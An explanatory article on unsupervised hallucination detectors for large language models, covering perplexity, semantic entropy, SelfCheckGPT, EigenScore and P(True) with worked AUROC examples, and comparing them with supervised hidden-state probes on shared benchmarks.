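# Why unsupervised hallucination detectors report modest performance, and what a standard benchmark would need to fix

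## What does a hallucination detector do, and when is it unsupervised?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write fluent text whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a false or unsupported answer from such a model. A hallucination detector gives each answer a score, which should be higher when a hallucination is more likely. Whoever runs the model can withhold the answers with high scores, pass them to a person for checking, or search for more evidence before replying. Many detectors are labeled "unsupervised", which roughly means that nobody had to mark answers as right or wrong to build them. The word covers several practices, and published comparisons often mix them.

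### Two kinds of hallucination

Merriam-Webster defines a hallucination as "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm" (quoted in Kalai and Vempala, 2023, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*). Some hallucinations are plain factual errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

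The other kind is a lack of support in a source the user has supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of a news article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the agency rejected it. A reader needs only the article to see that the summary is wrong.

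*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, points out that a statement may be true but absent from the source, or faithful to a source that is mistaken. Suppose the Ebola summary correctly named the vaccine's manufacturer and the article did not. That detail would count as a hallucination in a test set built around support, but as correct in one built around facts. A detector that gave the summary a low score would therefore be wrong on the first test set and right on the second.

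Benchmarks also differ in what they measure. Some score language models on how often they hallucinate, such as the public leaderboards Cossio lists, which include one from Vectara. Others score detectors on how well they pick out the bad answers from a fixed set in which each answer already has a verdict. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction. It separates HaluEval and HalluLens, which mainly supply examples of hallucination or study the behaviour itself, from HalluMix and its own benchmark, which runs 16 detectors on answers to 17 datasets. Only benchmarks that score detectors can show how good an unsupervised detector is. Even if a model rarely hallucinates, its few errors may be hard to detect because they look just like its correct answers.

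### What a detector can see

A language model writes in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 make an answer with a probability of 0.36. At the second token, half the probability went to other tokens, so the model was less certain there. The product shrinks as an answer gets longer, whatever its quality, so many detectors average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

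Sampling means drawing each token at random according to these probabilities, rather than always taking the most likely one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at a low temperature the model picks the most likely token nearly every time. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten answers per question at temperature 1 and one more at 0.1, which they treated as the model's best attempt. In their medical example, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the correct target of the drug sotorasib, the protein variant KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

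Before it arrives at any probabilities, the model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for the token, typically thousands of numbers long, and this vector is the token's hidden state. The probabilities come from the last layer alone. In the notation of Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*,

$$P = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{w}_o \mathbf{f}_L + \mathbf{b}_o),$$

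where $\mathbf{f}_L$ is the hidden state at the last layer $L$, $\mathbf{w}_o$ and $\mathbf{b}_o$ are learned weights, and softmax turns the resulting list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The last layer is not necessarily the best place to look for hallucinations. In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, Du and colleagues got their best detection from roughly the 8th to the 14th layer, and worse results further up. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, also place the stronger signal in intermediate layers, and note that the field has lacked a principled way to choose among them automatically. Anyone who builds a detector on hidden states therefore has to pick a layer somehow, and truth labels are the easiest guide.

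Li and colleagues sort detectors by what they need to see:

- Black-box detectors use only text. They may ask the model how confident it is, or sample several answers and check whether they agree.
- Gray-box detectors also use token probabilities.
- White-box detectors use hidden states or other internal signals, which in practice restricts them to models whose weights are open to inspection.

The names for these levels are not quite standard. Belikova and Rykov use only two levels and count token probabilities as white-box. A detector can also have versions at more than one level. Farquhar and colleagues normally weight their sampled answers by probability, but GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so for that model they counted how many answers shared a meaning.

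### Scoring a detector by hand

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Many papers print it as a percentage, so 78.64 means 0.7864.

Take six answers. A detector gives the three hallucinations scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the three correct answers scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs of one hallucination and one correct answer. The hallucination at 0.9 outscores all three correct answers. The one at 0.6 outscores two of them, and so does the one at 0.4. The detector gets seven pairs out of nine in the right order, so its AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

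Only the order of the scores matters here, so doubling every score changes nothing. There is also no need to set a threshold above which an answer counts as a hallucination, though anyone using the detector in practice has to set one.

Reversing the ranking, however, changes the AUROC a great deal. If the same detector gave its low scores to hallucinations, it would get two of the nine pairs right, an AUROC of 0.22. Its scores would be exactly as informative as before, and a handful of truth labels would be enough to show that they need flipping.

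### How much labelling is still "unsupervised"?

A truth label marks an answer as correct or hallucinated. Every evaluation needs these labels to compare with the detector's scores, but only some detectors are also built using them.

| Truth labels used to build the detector | Example | Usual name in papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Semantic entropy, perplexity | Unsupervised |
| None, but automatic guesses stand in for them | MIND, as first published | Unsupervised |
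| Only to pick a sign, layer or threshold | CCS | Unsupervised |
| To train a classifier | SAPLMA | Supervised |

Strictly, a detector is unsupervised only if it uses no truth labels at any stage, including when choosing the layer, direction or threshold. The detectors in the top two rows meet this definition, but those in the third do not.

Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. They call it unsupervised because it needs no labelled examples, though it uses a second language model, trained with some human involvement, to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. *Position* (2026), a paper on computer vision, argues that learning without labels still involves human supervision, and proposes a checklist for disclosing where that supervision enters. For hallucination detectors, the narrower question is whether anyone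 labelled answers as true or false, and nobody did for semantic entropy. However, Belikova and Rykov note that uncertainty scores typically need a calibrated threshold before use, a step that evaluation by AUROC does not include.

Pseudo-labels are guesses used in place of truth labels in training. In *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) produce them from Wikipedia for their detector, MIND. They cut an article off at a randomly chosen entity, such as a name, and let the model continue. If the continuation starts with the right entity, they label it correct. If the entity never appears in it, they label it a hallucination. A small neural network then learns to tell the two groups apart from the model's hidden states. No person reads the continuations, which saves the cost of annotation, but a label can be wrong because a model can depart from the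 article and still write something true.

HaloScope also uses pseudo-labels, but it is harder to classify as supervised or unsupervised. Du and colleagues score each unlabelled answer using the geometry of the hidden states, split the answers into two groups at a threshold, and train a classifier to tell the groups apart. They choose the layer, the threshold and one other setting on a separate validation set of 100 questions. The paper does not explicitly say that these 100 have truth labels, but they must if the settings were chosen by detection performance.

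Contrast-consistent search (CCS) shows how little labels can contribute. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pair each yes-no question with both of its answers and look for a direction in the hidden states along which the two answers get opposite verdicts. The training objective doesn't determine which end of that direction means "true". In the evaluation, they use the test labels to choose the more accurate reading, though they also describe a way to choose without labels in principle.

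Picking the better direction afterwards would help a detector that guesses at random only slightly on a balanced test set of 400 questions, the size of most of theirs, raising its average accuracy from 50% to about 52%. The effect is large on very small sets. With the six answers above, random scores would average an AUROC of 0.71. For a detector that does carry information, the choice of direction can make the difference between an AUROC of 0.22 and one of 0.78.

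SAPLMA is fully supervised. It trains a classifier on hidden states, with a truth label for every example. A detector can also use labels in its prompt. Farquhar and colleagues compare their method with one that asks the model whether its own answer is true, after showing it up to 20 example answers already marked true or false. They call this prompted method supervised "in-context".

These distinctions tend to disappear in results tables. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) groups CCS and MIND together as unsupervised. *PARALLAX* (2026) lists "label-free" and "unsupervised" as separate families.

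The most consequential case is *OpenHalDet*, which lists MIND as unsupervised but trains it on truth labels, because MIND's Wikipedia procedure does not carry over to the benchmark's varied tasks. For CCS, it uses labels only to fix the sign. On Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, this version of MIND reaches an overall AUROC of 0.75, and CCS reaches 0.57. A reader who took both detectors for unsupervised would attribute the gap to MIND's design, though much of it may come from the labels. *OpenHalDet*'s version of HaloScope also mixes the two approaches. It trains on pseudo-labels but uses truth labels to choose the number of directions, the sign and the threshold.

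### Why do without labels?

Authors most often give cost as the reason for avoiding labelled data. To test MIND, Su and colleagues had two annotators check every sentence against Wikipedia and Google, and kept only those on which both agreed. This left just over 3,300 sentences from six language models. Such labels also go out of date, because they apply to the output of particular models, here including Llama 2 and Falcon, and newer models make different mistakes. Du and colleagues likewise argue that labelled data would need continual renewal as models change.

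The cost argument has weakened since then because language models can now do much of the labelling. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) describes a detector whose training labels come from an LLM judge, a language model that compares each answer with reference evidence and marks the false passages. Developers can retrain such a detector for each new model without manual annotation, but they still need questions with known answers, and any mistakes the judge makes end up in the training labels.

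A classifier trained on one sort of question may also fail on another. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised detectors as effective but often unable to generalise across domains. Farquhar and colleagues found that their supervised baseline performed worse when trained and tested on questions from different datasets.

Cheaper labelling would do least to weaken the case for unsupervised detectors on questions that people cannot answer themselves. Burns and colleagues started from this problem. If human raters cannot tell whether an answer is true, they will reward answers that merely look true. A detector that needs no labels could in principle still work on such questions, but one that needs a hundred labelled answers to choose its layer could not, unless a layer chosen on easier questions also works on the harder ones.

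## How do unsupervised detectors turn uncertainty into a score?

The simplest unsupervised detectors need no training. Unlike CCS, HaloScope and MIND, which are trained on a model's hidden states, they apply a fixed formula to the model's token probabilities, to a set of answers to the same question, or to the model's reply when asked whether an answer is true. Most of them date from 2020 to 2024, and Li and colleagues still ran them in their 2026 benchmark.

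The question about the cancer drug sotorasib can serve as a running example. Suppose a model answers it ten times. Six answers name the right target, KRAS G12C, three name KRAS G12D, and one names a different protein, EGFR. (These counts are invented.)

### Perplexity and length-normalised entropy

Perplexity needs only one answer and the probabilities of its tokens. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, define it as

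$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the $t$-th. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 have an average negative logarithm of 0.34, which gives a perplexity of 1.41. The lowest possible value is 1, when every token has a probability of 1. Some papers leave out the exponential and still call the result perplexity. This makes no difference to AUROC, because the order of the answers stays the same.

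Uncertainty-based detectors rely on the assumption that a model spreads its probability over many tokens when it hasn't learned the relevant fact. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example of "Lionel Messi is a", after which "footballer" should get a high probability. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally plausible, and whichever one the model picks is likely to be wrong.

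*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) points out that perplexity takes only simple arithmetic to calculate, because the model already computes token probabilities while writing the answer. But many commercial services don't provide these probabilities, and another model's probabilities are a poor substitute. When Manakul and colleagues scored GPT-3's text with LLaMA's average token probabilities, the result was little better than guessing.

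Averaging can also hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the last letter of "G12D" and 0.95 to each of the other nine tokens in its answer. The answer's perplexity is 1.15. An answer with a probability of 0.85 at every token has a perplexity of 1.18, so it is scored as more suspicious even though none of its tokens had a low probability. Manakul and colleagues also tried scoring sentences by their least likely token instead of the average. This was better at finding false sentences and slightly worse at finding accurate ones.

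Perplexity was in use long before anyone applied it to hallucinations, so no single result established it as a detector. In *INSIDE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it on LLaMA-7B and measured an AUROC of 0.84 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.58 on SQuAD, which asks about Wikipedia passages. They attributed the higher score to TriviaQA's answers, which are mostly one or two words long. More recently, Liu and colleagues measured 0.63 for Llama-3.2-3B on commonsense questions.

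Length-normalised entropy extends the calculation to several sampled answers:

$$\hat{H} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{L^{(s)}}\log P(y^{(s)} \mid x),$$

where $S$ is the number of samples and $L^{(s)}$ is the length of sample $s$ in tokens. Dividing by length cancels the drop in probability that comes with length alone. If every token has a probability of 0.8, answers of five and twenty tokens contribute the same amount to $\hat{H}$.

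The measure comes from *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020). The paper combined the predictions of several models, called an ensemble, and tested whether its measures could flag errors and unfamiliar inputs in English-French and English-German translation and in speech recognition. Its results therefore provide little evidence about chatbots. Later work keeps the formula but samples from a single model, since training several large language models is usually too expensive. This means generating perhaps ten answers instead of one.

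*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) notes that dividing by length amounts to assuming that long answers are no less certain than short ones, an assumption with little theoretical support. In the paper's experiments, dividing by length affected results on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a supplied passage, where answers vary in length, but had no effect on TriviaQA.

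### Semantic entropy

Both measures mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. If a model splits its probability between "Paris is France's capital" and "France's capital is Paris", its uncertainty is only about wording. Kuhn and colleagues therefore group the sampled answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary.

Two answers go into the same cluster if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. DeBERTa, a smaller language model, tests this by classifying whether the first of two texts entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Its input includes the question with each answer, because "Paris" on its own doesn't entail anything. Each new answer is compared with only one member of each existing cluster, and starts its own cluster if it matches none of them.

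Semantic entropy is the entropy of the resulting distribution over meanings:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\log P(c \mid x).$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is the total probability of the answers in cluster $c$. In the discrete version, for models that don't reveal probabilities, it is simply the share of the samples in that cluster. The sotorasib answers form clusters of 6, 3 and 1, so

$$\mathrm{SE} = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.$$

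The entropy is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten answers that all differ in meaning would give $\ln 10$, or 2.30. Without the clustering step, ten differently worded answers would also give 2.30, even if they all named the same protein. Bouchard and Chauhan turn the entropy into a confidence score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the maximum, $\ln 10$, and subtracting the result from 1, which here gives 0.61.

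Everything depends on the entailment verdicts. A single mistake can change the score considerably:

| Mistake | Clusters | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| One G12C answer fails to match the other five | 5, 3, 1, 1 | 1.17 |
| The EGFR answer joins the G12C cluster | 7, 3 | 0.61 |
| None, with ten equivalent answers | 10 | 0 |
| One of ten equivalent answers fails to match | 9, 1 | 0.33 |

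The mistake in the last row affects even questions where the model gives the same answer all ten times. Such a question should get the lowest possible score, but one missed match ranks it above every question whose ten answers were grouped into a single cluster.

Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 samples from each dataset by hand and found that the verdicts were right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% of the time on CoQA. If errors at the TriviaQA rate fell at random, all nine comparisons needed to group ten equivalent answers would be right only about half the time. The true figure should be higher, since short answers often share wording. On CoQA, the verdicts' accuracy fell to 61% at a temperature of 1.5, where many of the answers were nonsense.

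The clusters can be unhelpful even when the verdicts are right. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers said 1998 and others said 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the two-way test separated them and the method wrongly flagged the answer. If the six G12C answers split evenly over a similar detail, the clusters would contain 3, 3, 3 and 1 answers, and the entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.31.

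The name "semantic entropy" also covers two formulas. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues estimated the entropy by averaging $-\log P(c \mid x)$ over the distinct clusters, which gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues weighted each cluster by its probability. If the shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are the probabilities, the 2023 formula gives 1.34 and the 2024 formula gives 0.90. The two formulas can also rank questions differently by uncertainty. The 2023 formula scores a 9-1 split higher than a 5-5 split (1.20 against 0.69), while the 2024 formula scores the 5-5 split higher (0.69 against 0.33).

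Generating the samples takes most of the compute. Ten answers make 45 possible pairs, each of which must be judged in both directions, but the procedure checks only nine pairs when all ten answers agree. Kuhn and colleagues report that DeBERTa processes a pair faster than their largest model generates a single token.

The tests of semantic entropy used OPT, a family of open models from Meta with up to 30 billion parameters. The main comparison used ten sampled answers to each of about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 from CoQA. With the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, against 0.80 and 0.75 for length-normalised entropy, a modest gain even by the standards of 2023. Simply counting the distinct meanings gave 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA.

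The gain was much larger in the 2024 paper in *Nature*. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment and tested six newer models, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on five datasets that included biomedical questions and mathematical word problems. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy scored 0.79 and length-normalised entropy 0.69. The larger gain may partly be because the models now answered in whole sentences, which can be reworded in more ways. But the models and most of the datasets were different too, so it is unclear from the two papers how much of the increase came from answer length.

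Longer texts are harder to score, because two biographies of the same person may agree on one fact and differ on another. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into separate claims. For each claim, they had a model write six questions that the claim might answer, collected three new answers to each question, for a total of 18, and averaged the entropies across questions. The method beat both alternatives they tried, but the test was small, with 150 claims about 21 people.

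### SelfCheckGPT

Semantic entropy measures how much the samples vary, so every answer to a given question gets the same score. SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul and colleagues, measures how well further samples support one particular answer. It scores each sentence of that answer separately, using only text.

The BERTScore variant looks for similar sentences. BERTScore measures the similarity of two sentences by comparing vectors that a language model computes for their words. The score for sentence $r_i$ is

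$$S_{\mathrm{BERT}}(i) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_k \mathcal{B}(r_i, s_k^n),$$

where $N$ is the number of samples, $s_k^n$ is the $k$-th sentence of sample $n$, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the BERTScore. Taking the maximum allows the samples to present their facts in a different order. The weakness is that similar sentences can contradict each other. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" and "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" share almost every word.

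The entailment variant tests for contradiction directly. An entailment model compares the sentence with each sample and produces a raw score for entailment, $z_e$, and one for contradiction, $z_c$. SelfCheckGPT converts these into

$$P(\mathrm{contradict} \mid r_i, S^n) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e} + e^{z_c}}$$

and averages over the samples. If the answer under test names G12C and every verdict is clear and right, four of the ten sotorasib samples contradict it and it scores 0.4. An answer naming G12D would score 0.7. The semantic entropy of the ten samples is 0.90 whichever answer the user sees.

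This formula leaves out the "neutral" verdict, which can distort the result when a sample doesn't mention the fact. Suppose the raw scores are 6 for neutral, 1 for contradiction and 0 for entailment. The probability of contradiction is under 1% when all three are counted, but 73% when neutral is left out.

For their test, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and drew 20 further samples for each. Annotators judged all 1,908 sentences in the passages and found 73% at least partly false. The researchers measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is not comparable with AUROC. Random guessing would score about 0.73 on this measure, the share of false sentences.

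The BERTScore variant reached 0.82, slightly below the 0.83 from GPT-3's average token probabilities. The entailment variant reached 0.93, and a third variant, which asked ChatGPT whether each sample supported the sentence, did slightly better. The same entailment model reached 0.91 when it checked the sentences against the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of GPT-3's samples. The samples were therefore about as useful as a short reference text for finding false sentences. These were strong results for 2023, although they come from one model and one kind of text.

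The method takes a lot of computation on long answers. Each passage had about eight sentences, so the entailment variant had to generate 20 extra passages and then make around 160 comparisons for each passage it checked. Adding more samples brought diminishing gains.

### EigenScore

EigenScore, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *INSIDE*, also measures disagreement between samples, but it uses the model's hidden states. It therefore requires white-box access, but no second model to judge meaning.

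For each of $K$ sampled answers, Chen and colleagues take the hidden state of the last token at the middle layer. Let $\mathbf{Z}$ be the table with these vectors as its columns. They compute a covariance matrix, a $K \times K$ table of how closely each pair of answers' vectors vary together:

$$\boldsymbol{\Sigma} = \mathbf{Z}^{\top}\mathbf{J}_d\mathbf{Z},$$

where $\mathbf{J}_d$ subtracts from each vector the average of its own entries. The score is

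$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\boldsymbol{\Sigma} + \alpha\mathbf{I}_K) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i.$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix after adding a small constant, $\alpha = 0.001$, to its diagonal to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. They measure how far the answers spread in independent directions.

For example, if two answers each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is $c$, the eigenvalues without $\alpha$ are $1+c$ and $1-c$. If the answers have identical vectors, $c$ is 1 and one eigenvalue is 0, so the determinant is also 0. If the vectors are uncorrelated, $c$ is 0 and both eigenvalues are 1, which raises the determinant to 1 and gives the more varied answers a higher score.

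Chen and colleagues report the eigenvalues for several real questions. When asked who had won the most Stanley Cups, LLaMA-7B gave the same answer every time. One eigenvalue was 5.24 and the other nine were at the floor of 0.001, which gave an EigenScore of −2.63 (these examples use base-10 logarithms). When asked where the body absorbs iron, the model gave different answers, including the small intestine, the liver and fatty tissue. Seven eigenvalues were above the floor, and the score was −1.40.

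Similarity here is a matter of degree, so a single judgment about whether two answers match cannot split a cluster in two. When asked which country the United States won its independence from, the model alternated between "Britain", "England" and "Great Britain", and the score stayed low at −2.23. However, this approach also assumes that hidden states lie close together when answers mean the same thing.

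The original experiments used LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, with ten samples per question at a temperature of 0.5. The AUROC figures for LLaMA-7B were:

| Detector | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.641 | 0.575 | 0.740 | 0.836 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.728 | 0.834 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
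| EigenScore | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.765 | 0.827 |

Lexical similarity is the average word overlap between samples. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches. EigenScore clearly led on CoQA and SQuAD, where the reference answers tend to be longer. On TriviaQA it was no better than perplexity, which needs only one generated answer. Chen and colleagues also report that EigenScore beat semantic entropy on CoQA, but they copied the semantic entropy figures from another paper, so that comparison is weaker than the ones in the table.

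The published EigenScore also clips the most extreme values in the model's second-to-last layer. Chen and colleagues hoped this would make the model less likely to repeat a wrong answer with confidence. Clipping raised AUROC by at most 0.018 across the detectors they tried it on.

INSIDE always uses the model's middle layer, so a new user needs no labels to choose one. The paper's comparison of layers, which did use labels, also favoured the middle. Clipping and scoring add about 0.06 seconds per question. Generating the ten samples takes nearly all of the time, but the whole procedure was still about ten times faster than SelfCheckGPT.

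### Asking the model

A more direct approach is to ask the model whether its answer is right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show the model a question and a proposed answer, and ask it to choose between "True" and "False". The probability it gives to "True" is called P(True), and the hallucination score is 1 − P(True). This takes one short extra query and access to token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues didn't have token probabilities for GPT-4, so they asked it ten times and counted how often it answered yes.

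Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, code and passage completion. They mainly found that larger models were better at judging their own answers. Judgement also improved when the prompt listed several of the model's other answers to the same question. For sotorasib, the prompt would list G12D and EGFR among the alternatives before the model judged G12C. P(True) then draws on disagreement between samples as well as on what the model learned in training, and it takes as much compute as the other sampling methods.

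P(True) is not strictly unsupervised when its prompt includes labelled examples, as it often does. It is unclear how much the method depends on them. Kadavath and colleagues found that adding examples mainly improved calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual success rates, and did less for AUROC. That suggests a prompt without labels could rank answers nearly as well. But Kuhn and colleagues say the method works poorly without examples, and they used ten. Even with up to 20 examples, P(True) had an average AUROC of only 0.70 in the 2024 tests by Farquhar and colleagues, which used models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It seemed to improve with model size, so that average may understate how well it works with much larger models.

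A black-box detector can also use the confidence a model states in words or as a number. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained a model to state in words how confident it was in its answers to arithmetic problems. Detectors that need no training ask for this confidence in the prompt. This approach relies on stated confidence tracking how often the model is right. Li and colleagues found that the usefulness of such statements varied strongly between models and tasks.

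Coarse scales also create ties between answers. Bouchard and Chauhan describe a prompt with three options, "incorrect", "uncertain" and "correct", scored as 0, 0.5 and 1. If the model calls nearly everything correct, most pairs of answers tie, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5. In their tests on question answering, token probabilities and disagreement between samples consistently beat asking a language model for a verdict. The ranking of individual scoring methods varied considerably between datasets.

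### The shared assumption

All of these detectors assume that a model is less certain, or less consistent, when it is wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reasoning, which is that a model tends to answer even when it lacks the knowledge to do so. Those answers are arbitrary, so they differ from one sample to the next.

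This holds up well on average. In the TriviaQA experiments by Kuhn and colleagues, ten samples contained an average of 3.9 distinct meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. But semantic entropy won't catch an error that a model makes consistently, as Sebastian Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024). Every sampled answer to the Stanley Cup question was the Detroit Red Wings, which is wrong, yet the EigenScore was −2.63, the same as for a question the model got right every time.

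## How far do they trail supervised probes on the same answers?

A supervised probe learns from labelled examples how a model's hidden states differ between correct and wrong answers, so it doesn't rely on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. In *OpenHalDet*, the best detector that used no truth labels scored 4 to 6 points (0.04 to 0.06 AUROC) below the best one trained on them, depending on the language model. Other label-free detectors trailed by up to 18 points.

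### How to build a probe

A probe needs labelled text, a place in the model to read from, and a classifier. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) made simple choices for all three when they built SAPLMA, the probe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*.

Their labelled text was 6,084 short statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Most were made from tables, which takes almost no manual work. For example, a false statement about hydrogen replaces its atomic number, 1, with 34 from another row. The statements about scientific facts came from ChatGPT, so two people checked them, and the researchers dropped 48 that either person questioned.

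Azaria and Mitchell fed each statement to a language model and kept the hidden state at the final word, when the model has processed the whole statement. Both of their models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, have 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. They expected the last layer to deal mainly with the next token and the early layers with low-level features of the text. They didn't know in advance which layer would work best, so they tried five, from the middle of the model to the end.

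The simplest classifier is a linear probe,

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b),$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are weights learned from the labelled examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If $p$ is the probability that the statement is true, the hallucination score is $1 - p$. SAPLMA first passes $\mathbf{h}$ through three small layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, which lets it learn patterns that a linear probe can't.

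That classifier has about 1.1 million weights but was trained on only around 5,000 statements, so it might have memorised them. To test this, Azaria and Mitchell trained it on randomly shuffled labels. It fitted 62.5% of its training statements, compared with 86.4% with the real labels, so it was not just memorising.

Azaria and Mitchell always tested the classifier on a topic it had not seen in training. With the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, compared with 50% for guessing. OPT's best layer was the 20th, and its last layer averaged only 64%. On 245 sentences that OPT had written, the 28th layer did best, with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the 20th. They had no explanation for why the best layer changed.

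Asking OPT whether the statements were true, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave an accuracy of just 54%. But GPT-4 correctly judged 84% of OPT's 245 sentences, while SAPLMA reached 71% even with a threshold tuned on some of them. Asking a model whether a statement is true can therefore be much more accurate than the OPT result suggested.

### Every detector on the same answers

Li and colleagues set out to compare detectors without the usual differences in models, prompts and questions. Eight of their 17 datasets are question answering, including TriviaQA, SQuAD and CoQA. The rest cover answers based on retrieved documents, news summaries, mathematics, science problems, code, calls to software tools, and multilingual reading comprehension. The main experiments use Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, and Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B from the Chinese company Alibaba. (The numbers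 before the B give the size in billions of parameters.)

A model answers each question once, and all the detectors score that answer. Detectors that need more samples all use the same five. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, compares the answer with the references and labels it as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. Li and colleagues leave out the abstentions, then divide each dataset into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data, with the same share of hallucinations in each split.

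The overall AUROC is the plain average over the 17 datasets. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with SelfCheckGPT in two versions:

| Detector | Overall AUROC | What it used truth labels for |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.757 | Training |
| MIND | 0.742 | Training |
| Self-evaluation | 0.718 | Nothing |
| PRISM | 0.693 | Training |
| Perplexity | 0.648 | Nothing |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.648 | Nothing |
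| SAR | 0.629 | Nothing |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.625 | Nothing |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.622 | Training |
| Lexical similarity | 0.609 | Nothing |
| EigenScore | 0.609 | Nothing |
| CCS | 0.603 | Choosing the sign |
| Stated confidence | 0.595 | Nothing |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 0.593 | Nothing |
| Semantic entropy | 0.588 | Nothing |
| ICR Probe | 0.587 | Training |
| HaloScope | 0.585 | Choosing settings |

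Self-evaluation is a form of P(True) with no labelled examples in the prompt. SAR weights the uncertainty of each sample by its similarity to the others. PRISM trains a classifier on hidden states obtained with a special prompt, and ICR Probe trains one on how attention and hidden states change from layer to layer.

Among label-free detectors, self-evaluation trails SAPLMA by 4 points, perplexity by 11 and semantic entropy by 17. A paper that tested only one of these detectors could report its gap as the performance lost by doing without labels. *PARALLAX* reports a far wider gap on a test set called HaluBench, where supervised probes reached up to 0.91 and every label-free detector stayed near chance.

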